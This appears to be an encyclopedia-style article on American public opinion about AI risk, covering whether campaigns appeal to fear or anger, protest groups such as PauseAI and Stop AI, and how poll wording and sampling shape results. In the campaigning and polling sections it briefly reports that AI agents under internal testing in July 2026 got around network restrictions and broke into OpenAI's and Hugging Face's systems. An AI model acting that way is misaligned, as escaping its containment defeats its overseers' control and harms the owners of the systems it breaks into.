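# Public Opinion on AI Risk, and Whether Fear or Anger Moves People to Act on It

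## What is the dispute over fear and anger in AI campaigning?

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). It includes present harms, which people already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs, higher electricity bills, deepfakes and harm to children. It also includes existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Polls find that most Americans are worried about AI. Groups that want governments to slow or stop AI development need some of those people to act, but disagree about which emotion will move them to do so. Some groups appeal to fear by warning of catastrophe, while others appeal to anger by blaming AI companies.

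Campaigners can use the same danger to appeal to fear or to anger. Suppose a future AI system pursues aims its makers never intended and nobody can shut it down. One campaigner writes, "Advanced AI may escape human control." Another writes, "Companies are taking that risk with your life without asking you." Readers learn of the danger from either message, but from the second they also learn that particular people chose to run the risk without readers' consent.

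Fear is what people feel when they face a threat that seems uncertain and hard to control; surveys often record it as worry or anxiety. A fear appeal is a message that stresses a danger in order to change what people believe or do. Anger is what people feel when they face a harm or injustice they blame on someone. Fear doesn't require someone to blame, so people fear earthquakes but are seldom angry at them. Moral outrage is anger at the violation of a moral rule, and the victim may be a stranger, so someone who doesn't fear for her own life could still be outraged that a company is risking other people's.

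Choosing between the two versions is framing, which means presenting an issue so that some of its aspects, causes or culprits stand out. Both versions may be true, but neither gives readers anything to do, and frightened or furious readers who see nothing useful to do may well do nothing. They lack what psychologists call efficacy, the belief that an action would work and that one can take it. Collective efficacy is the same belief about a group. For example, a voter may think her own letter to Congress would be useless but still expect ten thousand letters to have an effect.

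### Belief, salience, policy support and action

Campaigners who talk of winning over the public can mean four different things. Belief is thinking that a risk is real. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Policy support is favouring a law or other measure. Action is donating, calling a legislator, protesting, or voting for a candidate because of the issue. A person can, without contradiction, tell a pollster that losing control of AI worries them, name the cost of living as the country's biggest problem, approve of compulsory safety tests, and never contact their senator.

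*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in the survey it draws on, of about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Focus group participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat from AI to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The lead author works at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and the paper partly argues for doing so. It says salience matters because elites and institutions mostly settle policy among themselves on issues the public ranks low.

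Public support for AI policy is easy to overrate. In a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, 72% of respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* That answer does not necessarily mean they would back a particular bill, let alone vote on it. In *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), the British branch of the protest group PauseAI expects worry to spread as AI improves but warns that concern does not by itself become coordinated action. It sees its job as providing the training, local groups and lobbying plans that would turn concern into action.

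### From inside work to street protest

People worried about existential risk from AI used to work mostly out of public view, taking jobs in AI laboratories, government or think tanks. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, calls this the "inside game". It continued after 2023 and had results. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute to test advanced models, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 included testing and transparency rules that safety advocates had sought. But the Trump administration rescinded Biden's order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law.

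AI campaigning turned towards the public in the spring of 2023. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). More than 30,000 people signed it, asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter uses both the fear and anger frames. Its signatories ask whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and in the next sentence they insist that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

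Two months later, on 30 May according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a narrower appeal. Its *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It names a threat but blames no one. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did academic researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The executives would have been unlikely to sign a statement that accused them. The center said it wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts see how many others took them seriously. A long and varied list of signatories served that purpose better than assigning blame would have.

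No pause followed. In *The Pause Letter*, a retrospective written for the Future of Life Institute a year later, Aguirre (2024) put more emphasis on blame, arguing that the companies had admitted the danger, sped up anyway, and were "placing profit above people". In 2025 the institute published another statement, which has since gathered more than 134,000 signatures. It calls for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) until there is both strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it is safe.

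Protest groups formed around the same time as the letters. Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first action was a demonstration outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI's *About Us* gives the aim as pausing development of the most advanced AI until developers can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control. By May 2024 the group was coordinating protests in thirteen countries. It is now a federation of national chapters, with PauseAI US fully independent, and it forbids members to break the law. The British chapter focuses on future, more powerful systems and aims for a measured tone.

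Stop AI, based across the bay from San Francisco, is smaller and more confrontational. It demands a complete end to developing superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as a person). Police have arrested several of its members at non-violent protests since 2024, though few people usually attend its events (Gazetteer SF, *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, 2026). In February 2025, members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. A jury convicted one of them, the retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespassing and other offences in June 2026 (CBS News, *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*, 2026). She began a seven-day jail term that August.

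The movement broadened in 2026. In February PauseAI UK marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns on present harms and wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that about 300 people came at the peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the summer before. PauseAI UK says the two groups turned out in equal numbers, so a good part of the growth came from people with other grievances. Irreplaceable, founded by climate activists and civil rights and union leaders, began work in August. Its declared goal is to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI". Its walkout in October reached 50 American cities and campuses, although only about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, one with a sign reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech", according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’*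 (2026). Stop The AI Race, which is separate from Stop AI, drew about 150 people in San Francisco in mid-November and held rallies in about twenty cities to ask for a treaty between the United States and China. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* describes placards about a race over a cliff.

By then, warnings were also coming from inside the laboratories. In July 2026, during internal testing, AI agents got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later called the incident a warning about increasingly capable agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reports, citing the Guardian, that more than 1,000 researchers at leading laboratories signed a letter about a "real risk"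 that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it.

An insider's warning can prompt fear, because it is evidence that the danger is real, or anger, because it is evidence that the people creating the danger know about it. Kaufmyn took it the second way before she went to jail, calling it "absolutely frightening and appalling" that chief executives and experts knew the dangers and pressed on.

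### What campaigners disagree about

An early exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk write, contains most of the positions in this dispute. The user tcelferact complained that posts with titles like "We're All Gonna Die" were so distressing that they put readers off the forum, and asked authors to decide what they wanted readers to do before alarming them. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that despair and general anxiety leave people passive, while anger and moral outrage rally them. He conceded that outrage feeds tribalism, can motivate violence and gets in the way of clear analysis. Another commenter cared more about whether a post was true than about how it made people feel.

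The dispute has more than two sides. Tcelferact's request is about efficacy, and a campaign could meet it with either a frightening or an infuriating message. The writer Erik Hoel, whom Transformer quotes, wanted both emotions when he urged AI safety advocates in 2023 to copy the climate movement's "panic, lobbying, and outrage". The policy writer Anton Leicht opposes building a mass movement at all, because he expects crude slogans to come to dominate it.

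The dispute over whether to appeal to fear or anger is often confused with a separate one over which danger to talk about. Trippenbach and colleagues urge campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, but a message about jobs or extinction can appeal to either emotion. A person can fear losing her job, or be angry at the employer who replaces her to save money. The Center for AI Safety described the risk of extinction without blaming anyone, whereas David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the safety non-profit Evitable, said at a Stop AI press conference that the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". If a message about jobs does better than one about extinction, that alone does not show whether campaigners should frighten people or make them angry.

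### What surveys, correlations and experiments can show

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each respondent answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Messages about jobs scored highest on average and messages about existential risk lowest. Forcing a choice avoids the common problem of respondents rating everything as important, but the scores are relative, so messages on the lowest-scoring theme may still move some of the people who read them. Each respondent also saw a typical message about three times, which left no unexposed group for comparison. The survey recorded what people said at one moment, and finding a message compelling is not the same as signing a petition, so the results show at most what Trippenbach and colleagues call the "potential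 to mobilize".

In August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, criticising Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments. The company had not given the AI Security Institute access to its model Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later it gave the institute early access to the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, and *One year of PauseAI UK* lists this in the group's track record. The only evidence offered that the letter led to the early access is the timing. Google may have responded to the letter, to the TIME article that broke the story or to private conversations with officials, or it may have planned the access all along.

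It is also hard to tell whether an emotion causes people to act. If a poll found that angry people protested more than frightened people did, anger might have led them to protest. But protesting alongside other angry people could just as easily have made them angry, or a long-standing distrust of large companies might have caused both.

A randomised experiment addresses such rival explanations by assigning people at random to read different messages. Researchers call it a survey experiment when they run it inside a survey. Suppose they show 1,000 people the threat version from the opening example and another 1,000 the culprit version, then offer everyone a form for emailing their representative. Because people were assigned at random, the two groups should differ little in age, politics or distrust of companies. If 50 people in the threat group and 80 in the culprit group send the email,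 the rates are 5% and 8%. That gap of three percentage points has a margin of error of about two, and the wording is the most likely reason for it.

Even in this design, the researcher assigns only the message and can only hope that it produces the intended emotion. The culprit version might have worked because it angered people, because it frightened them more than the threat version did, or because it pointed to somebody whom a legislator could restrain. Asking readers how they felt helps, but nobody assigned those feelings at random, so any link between them and the emails is only a correlation. Many experiments also measure only what people say they would do a few minutes after reading one text, while a real campaign lasts for months and its opponents respond. Most research on anger in politics concerns issues other than AI. How well its findings apply to AI depends on whether people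 see the harm as clearly, and can name a culprit as easily, as they could on those issues.

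## How are attitudes toward AI danger measured, and how much does the wording matter?

Most of the evidence on public attitudes to AI danger comes from polls, and the headline figures seem to conflict. In an October 2026 survey by the polling firm Ipsos for ABC and the Washington Post, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll days earlier, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk (CNA, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*). But when YouGov surveyed 51,993 people for the AI company Anthropic (2026) in late 2025, only 27% worried about AI going rogue, the lowest figure for any of the 20 harms listed (The Decoder, *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and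 their independent*). All three results can be true at once, and how pollsters find people and what they ask them help explain why.

### Finding and weighting respondents

In a probability sample, pollsters choose at random whom to contact. Quinnipiac University's pollsters dial randomly generated phone numbers. Pew Research Center, Gallup, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos use online panels whose members were recruited at random, mostly by mail to randomly selected addresses. Opt-in panels, which are cheaper, take anyone who signs up. YouGov's is one of the best known.

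Opt-in polls and polls of randomly recruited panels can give very different results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, recalls an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Some people click through online surveys carelessly or for fun, and a few such answers can make a rare opinion look several times more common than it is, while barely changing the result for a common one.

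Anthropic and CBS News both describe their YouGov samples as nationally representative. The phrase usually means the sample matches the census on traits such as age, sex and education. Pollsters achieve this partly by weighting the answers. If graduates make up 35% of adults but 50% of respondents, each graduate's answer gets a weight of 0.7 and each non-graduate's gets 1.3.

Weighting can't correct for traits the pollster leaves out. Anthropic weighted by state, age, gender, education and race or ethnicity, but not by how much people use AI. In its survey, 54% of those who use AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who don't use it at all. If people who join online panels use AI more than others of the same age and education, the survey understated the public's worry.

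The margin of error covers only chance variation in who is sampled. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so 1,330 people give about ±2.7 percentage points when *p* is 50%. Weighting reduces precision because some people's answers then count much more than others'. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,330 people, had a design effect of 1.68. Its results are therefore about as precise as those from a simple random sample of 1,330 / 1.68, or roughly 790 people, and the margin grows to about ±3.5 points. The advocacy group Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) has a stated margin of ±2.19 points, which is what the formula gives for 2,000 people with no allowance for weighting.

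Anthropic's large sample has a margin of error of ±0.6 points, but a large sample does not prevent errors caused by a confusing question or an unusual panel. Ipsos (2026) warns in the notes to an April poll that "sampling error is not the only cause of differences in polls."

Whoever pays for a poll usually chooses the questions and decides which answers to publish. Sponsors of AI polls include news organisations such as Reuters, research centres such as Pew, companies such as Anthropic, and advocacy groups. They often hire the same firms. Ipsos works for both Reuters and ABC, and YouGov for both CBS and Anthropic, so a respected pollster's name doesn't guarantee a fair question. It is also not unusual for sponsors to hold results back. CBS News (2026) published a questionnaire from May with some questions marked as held for future release.

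### Question formats and their biases

In the simplest format, people agree or disagree with a statement. In the Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 69% of 1,800 registered voters agreed that AI will "eliminate or reduce job opportunities". But some people agree with almost anything, because agreeing is polite or takes less effort. Researchers call this acquiescence. A pollster can check for it by giving half the sample the opposite statement.

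Yes-or-no questions have the same weakness. In the CBS poll in May, 78% said AI companies were trying to replace human workers and 78% said they were trying to give themselves more power, but 71% also said they were trying to make scientific and medical advances. These answers are consistent, since a company could want all three, but some people may have said yes out of habit, and the question had no "not sure" option.

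A forced choice between two statements prevents people from agreeing with both, but it can hide concerns they share. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Respondents who found both prospects terrifying still had to pick one, so the 33% is not the total share concerned about autonomous AI.

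The answers a poll offers matter just as much. In mid-September 2026 the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico whether AI development should pause or continue. TheBlaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 48% chose a pause, 31% chose continuing and 22% didn't know. When Quinnipiac offered four options about two weeks later, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would probably prefer a milder option. But the samples and wording also differed, so the 18-point gap in support for stopping doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the extra options.

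When people choose hopes or fears from a list, the results depend on how many they may pick. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to pick up to three things "most likely to cause human extinction". Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34% and a pandemic 26%. Anyone who ranked AI fourth couldn't pick it, however likely they thought it was. Anthropic limited people to three hopes for AI from a list of 17 but let them flag as many fears as they liked. The most popular hope, curing diseases, got 48% and the most common fear, job loss, got 64%. Because the limits differed, these figures don't show that fear of job loss is more widespread than hope for cures, and Anthropic cautions against comparing them.

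Open questions avoid suggesting answers. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), 1,087 adults spoke their answers into a microphone, and the firm transcribed and sorted them. This method works well for learning which worries come to mind unprompted but poorly for counting how many people believe in a particular danger, since a person who talks about her job for a minute may also believe that AI could kill everyone. The results also depend heavily on how the analysts sort the answers.

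Pollsters can also ask people to estimate risk as a number. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked Americans about the risk of extinction within 10 years and within 50. Numerical answers can be compared directly with the probabilities that AI researchers give. But people with no idea often answer 50%, and few have an intuitive sense of the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in ten thousand. Questions that use words are easier to answer, but the answers are harder to interpret because a "significant risk" may mean 5% to one person and 40% to another. An early academic survey defined its terms to reduce this ambiguity. The questionnaire in GovAI's *Appendix B* defines a "global risk" as something that could do significant harm to at least a tenth of the world's population. This told respondents the scale of the harm, though reading the definition may also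 have made them think of disasters.

### Our World in Data's five surveys

Since every format has a bias, Roser looked for results that held across formats. In November 2026 he compared five recent surveys for Our World in Data, a research publication he founded. All five used probability samples and published their full wording. In each survey, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively.

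The gap between negative and positive views depends heavily on the answers available. Pew asked whether people felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, more excited than concerned, or equally both, and 52% were more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% equally both. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, with no middle answer, and 55% said harm and 34% good. The ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, which also offered no middle answer, asked whether AI was good or bad for society, and 57% said bad and 42% good.

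The negative share is only five points higher on the ABC question than on Pew's, while the positive share is 33 points higher. Many people in the middle may lean towards AI when they have to choose. The questions may also measure different things, since someone can feel more concerned than excited about AI and still judge it good for society on balance. Roser's comparison can't separate these explanations, but either way "five to one" is a poor summary of how Americans divide over AI.

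Answers also depend on whom or what AI is supposed to harm. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 49% called it bad for them personally. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports on a Fox News poll in which voters who thought AI hurt privacy outnumbered those who thought it helped by 50 points. The gap was five points for people's daily lives.

### Eight questions about catastrophe

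Roser's five questions are about AI in general. Results vary even more across questions about catastrophe. The table below adds several polls to the three at the start of this section. The additions include a poll by the magazine The Argument, discussed in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), and an earlier Reuters poll from Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025).

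| Poll and date | Sample | Question (pollster's exact words in quotation marks) | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | US adults | Whether AI will have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately can't control | 67% say it will | Ipsos |
| Demand Progress, 6–11 September 2025 | 2,000 adults, online | Whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, with weapons of mass destruction and "blackmailing users" as examples | 63% yes, 17% no, 20% unsure | Demand Progress |
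| Anthropic/YouGov, 1 November–11 December 2025 | 51,993 people aged 16 and over, online | Which of 20 harms concern you personally, and how worried you are about each; one was AI going rogue | 27% at least somewhat worried | Anthropic, The Decoder |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely | Jain |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | TheBlaze |
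| Quinnipiac, released 30 September 2026 | US adults | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all | Quinnipiac University Poll, Roser |
| Reuters/Ipsos, ended 5 October 2026 | Registered voters | Whether AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future | 62% say it could | CNA |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults, randomly recruited panel | How high the risk of human extinction is from the growth of AI | 33% high | ABC News, Roser |

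Much of the spread between polls comes from how much danger respondents must see to be counted. In Politico's poll, the share counted as thinking AI will destroy humanity is 17% if only "almost certain" counts, 37% with "significant" added, and 63% with "moderate" added as well. The last two figures are close to ABC's 33% for a high risk and Reuters' 62% for "could". The Argument's 27% for "likely" falls between Politico's two stricter cut-offs. The close match is partly luck, since the polls had different samples and wordings, but stricter cut-offs give lower shares, as one would expect.

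A voter who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% could give answers that sound worried in one poll and unworried in another without changing her mind. She would tell Reuters that AI could endanger humanity, and might tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, because a 10% chance of everyone dying is dreadful. But she would tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely. Her answer to ABC would depend on whether she takes "high risk" to mean that a catastrophe is probable or that the chance of one is unacceptable.

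Headlines often lose these distinctions. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) has a line above its account of the Politico poll about "two-thirds" of respondents warning of moderate risk. Only 26% chose "moderate", and the larger figure also includes everyone who chose something worse. ABC's 33% may instead understate concern, because it leaves out anyone who saw a moderate risk. It may also combine two answers, since *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* (iDNES.cz), a Czech account that draws on the Washington Post, describes the poll's figure for job losses as the share who saw a "high or very high" risk.

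Quinnipiac's 73% measures concern, which isn't quite the same as belief, though Roser takes it to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. Some of the 14% who were "not so concerned" may think the risk is real but small, and some of the 35% who were "somewhat concerned" may have been giving a cautious answer to an alarming question.

Anthropic's 27% is harder to explain by cut-offs, because Anthropic counted anyone who was even somewhat worried, which might have brought its figure nearer to Quinnipiac's 73%. Quinnipiac asked about human survival in a separate question, whereas Anthropic asked people to flag, from a list of 20 harms, the ones that concerned them *personally*. People given a long list tend to mark the items that stand out and pass over the rest. Anthropic also kept people who skipped the question or didn't know in the total, which lowers every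 percentage. The phrase "going rogue" may also have made the risk sound fictional.

Timing may also help explain the gap. Anthropic's survey ended months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and before the warnings of that September. Yet the Reuters/Ipsos question got roughly the same result in August 2025 as in October 2026, so events seem to have persuaded few people that AI *could* endanger humanity. They may have made people who already thought so more worried, which that question wouldn't measure. Putting Anthropic's list and Quinnipiac's question to random halves of one sample would show how much of the gap is due to format, but nobody has done this.

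How people rank the dangers of AI varies less between surveys than how worried they say they are. Of the dangers ABC reported, human extinction was the one the fewest people rated "high risk", behind AI hacking secure systems (73%), job losses (65%), people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62%) and inequality (54%). Rogue AI also came last in Anthropic's survey. People worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. Anthropic found this using a list, and Quinnipiac using a forced choice. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same pattern in a September survey, although most respondents worried about both.

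### Answers from people who have thought little about AI

People without a settled view can still answer a poll question, and they tend to form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind, such as a headline, a film or the previous question. When the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans in March how much they felt they knew about AI, 34% said just some and 19% hardly anything. In September 2026, the idea that experts put odds on human extinction was still new to many people. That month, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls an online panic. The Politico poll began within days of that report.

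Pollsters can let people without an opinion say that they don't know, but many don't make it easy. In January 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) offered "not sure" as an answer to a question about AI's long-term effect on society. Of 8,559 respondents, 29% chose it, while 39% were pessimistic and 18% optimistic. When a telephone respondent volunteers "I don't know", Pew Research Center (2026) records no answer unless "not sure" was one of the choices. Online respondents who aren't offered that choice must pick an answer they don't hold or skip the question. A small "don't know" share may therefore reflect only the design of the questionnaire.

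In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI as a top issue. Some of them may not really believe it, and may have used the question to register a general dislike of AI. Others may believe it but see nothing to be done, or expect the danger so far in the future that rent and healthcare come first. The poll doesn't distinguish between these groups. The pollster Lakshya Jain argues that the danger remains theoretical to voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move very quickly.

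Ignorance does not explain all worry about AI. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), people who knew more about AI's current abilities were more likely to recognise the risks of advanced AI and to support stronger regulation. If worry came only from ignorance, one would expect the opposite. But the finding is a correlation, and people who are already worried may read more about AI. The institute also campaigns for stronger regulation and wider recognition of these risks.

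### Do advocacy groups' polls inflate support?

Polls by groups that want AI slowed or regulated do not always find more concern than other polls, though sceptics often dismiss them on the grounds that such groups write questions to get the answers they want. Demand Progress's question on dangerous uses of AI did mention nuclear and biological weapons before people could answer, and it mentioned no benefits. But the result was 63%, no higher than several figures from news organisations that year and the next. The Tech Oversight Project's 69% for AI reducing job opportunities was also lower than the 84% of voters who saw AI as a threat to American workers in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of October 2026.

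Polls from 2023 provide better evidence of inflation. The AI Policy Institute, which lobbies for regulation, reported that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that May, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation, according to The Star's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The gap is 15 points, but "eventually" makes the institute's statement easier to accept, and the institute's figure is for voters rather than all adults.

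The AI Policy Institute's methods seem reasonably careful. For *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), it surveyed 3,969 likely voters through web panels and adjusted the weights for whether people passed attention checks. Its stated margin of error is 2.1 points, wider than the 1.6 that the simple formula would give for a sample of that size.

Rethink Priorities' repeat of a YouGov poll on pausing some AI research is a more direct test. The organisation has close ties to people who worry about existential risk, so if the sceptics were right, it should have found more support than YouGov did. It found less, with 51% in favour and 25% against, compared with 58–61% in favour in YouGov's versions. Rethink Priorities thought its somewhat more neutral framing might explain the difference.

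Leaving out a policy's drawbacks can easily slant a survey question about it. Demand Progress asked whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them, without mentioning any drawbacks. Quinnipiac asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were still in favour. That is strong evidence that support for safety rules isn't just a product of one-sided questions, though people who already dislike AI may not see slower development as much of a drawback. A question that mentioned higher prices or falling behind China would be a harder test.

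So the general charge against advocacy polls is weak, at least for published results. A poll's wording is a better guide to its bias than its sponsor is. But a group can ask 40 questions, all fairly worded, and release only the ten that suit it, and readers who see only those ten can't tell that it left out the rest.

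## What does the public think about AI danger, and how has that changed?

Americans became much more worried about AI in 2023 and have stayed that way. Pew Research Center has the longest consistent record, having asked about concern and excitement every year since 2021. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to its report *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The table gives the percentage for each year.

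| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Almost all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in late 2022, was reaching a mass audience. Wording may explain a little of the difference from 2021. Roser points out that Pew's first survey asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples, which sounds tamer than AI does now. Pew nevertheless reports the answers as one trend.

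The national figure has hardly changed since 2023, but only because age groups shifted in opposite directions. Concern among adults under 30 rose by 16 points in the last two years. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell every year, from 59% to 47%. Young adults were the least concerned group in 2021, and a majority of them are now more concerned than excited.

Two other series show opinion becoming more negative between 2025 and 2026. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Much of that rise seems to have come from people making up their minds, since the share without an opinion fell by seven points, while the share expecting more good than harm fell by only four, from 38% to 34%.

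Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% answer more harm, up from 31% a year earlier. That is about the same as the 40% recorded in 2023, though a comparison with 2025 alone would suggest that the public is turning against AI. Among adults under 30, however, the share has risen from 30% in 2023 to 47% now.

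Pew's figure rose by only two points in a year when Gallup's rose by eight. One plausible reason is that many people who were already more concerned than excited in 2025 still thought AI did as much good as harm, and have since changed their minds.

All three pollsters found that more people now expect AI to destroy jobs. Pew found that 71% expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup found that 79% expect fewer over the next ten years, up six points in a year, and Quinnipiac's figure rose from 56% to 70%. Most workers don't expect to lose their own job, though. In March, 30% of employed people told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% eleven months earlier.

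### Did the events of summer 2026 change opinion?

After the Hugging Face break-in in July and the Anthropic researcher's resignation in September, the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society. That was up from 36% in August and the highest share since the pollsters first asked in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Only 11% called the impact positive, and the other half weren't sure or didn't answer.

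The rise could be chance. Two random samples of the same public will usually differ a little even if nobody has changed their mind, and the standard error of the difference measures how much. For shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ in samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, it is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂).

Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,215 adults for Reuters on 21–24 August, presumably in the survey that produced the 36%. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. That gives

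√(0.36 × 0.64/1,215 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,277) ≈ 0.0194,

or 1.94 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 3.8 points, so the real change could be anything from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 6.8. If opinion had stayed the same, a gap of three points or more in one direction or the other would still turn up about one time in eight. Weighting makes the estimate less precise still. The margins that Ipsos and Reuters state for the two polls imply a margin of about four points for the difference.

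So the rise isn't statistically significant, but opinion may still have changed, because polls of this size can't reliably detect modest shifts. Opinion would have to move by about 5.4 points for two such polls to have an 80% chance of finding a significant change.

The August figure is also a poor baseline for judging the summer's incidents, because it may already include people who changed their minds when they first heard about the July break-in. Comparing August with September mostly tests the effect of the resignation and the companies' appeals.

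Quinnipiac polled before and after all of these events. In late September, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac calls "little changed" from March. Judging by this question, opinion soured before the summer and did not sour further during it. But people can be alarmed by AI agents that break into other companies' computers without expecting those agents to harm their own daily lives. YouGov's mid-September poll for the Economist did find growing concern, as reported in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

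Americans' opposition to local data centres grew quickly over a few months, but their view of AI's effect on the country did not clearly change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center polled Americans in February and March and again in June and July, mostly the same people both times. Opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%, a change of 11.8 points with a margin of error of about five. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, well within the margin of error.

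### What Americans want done

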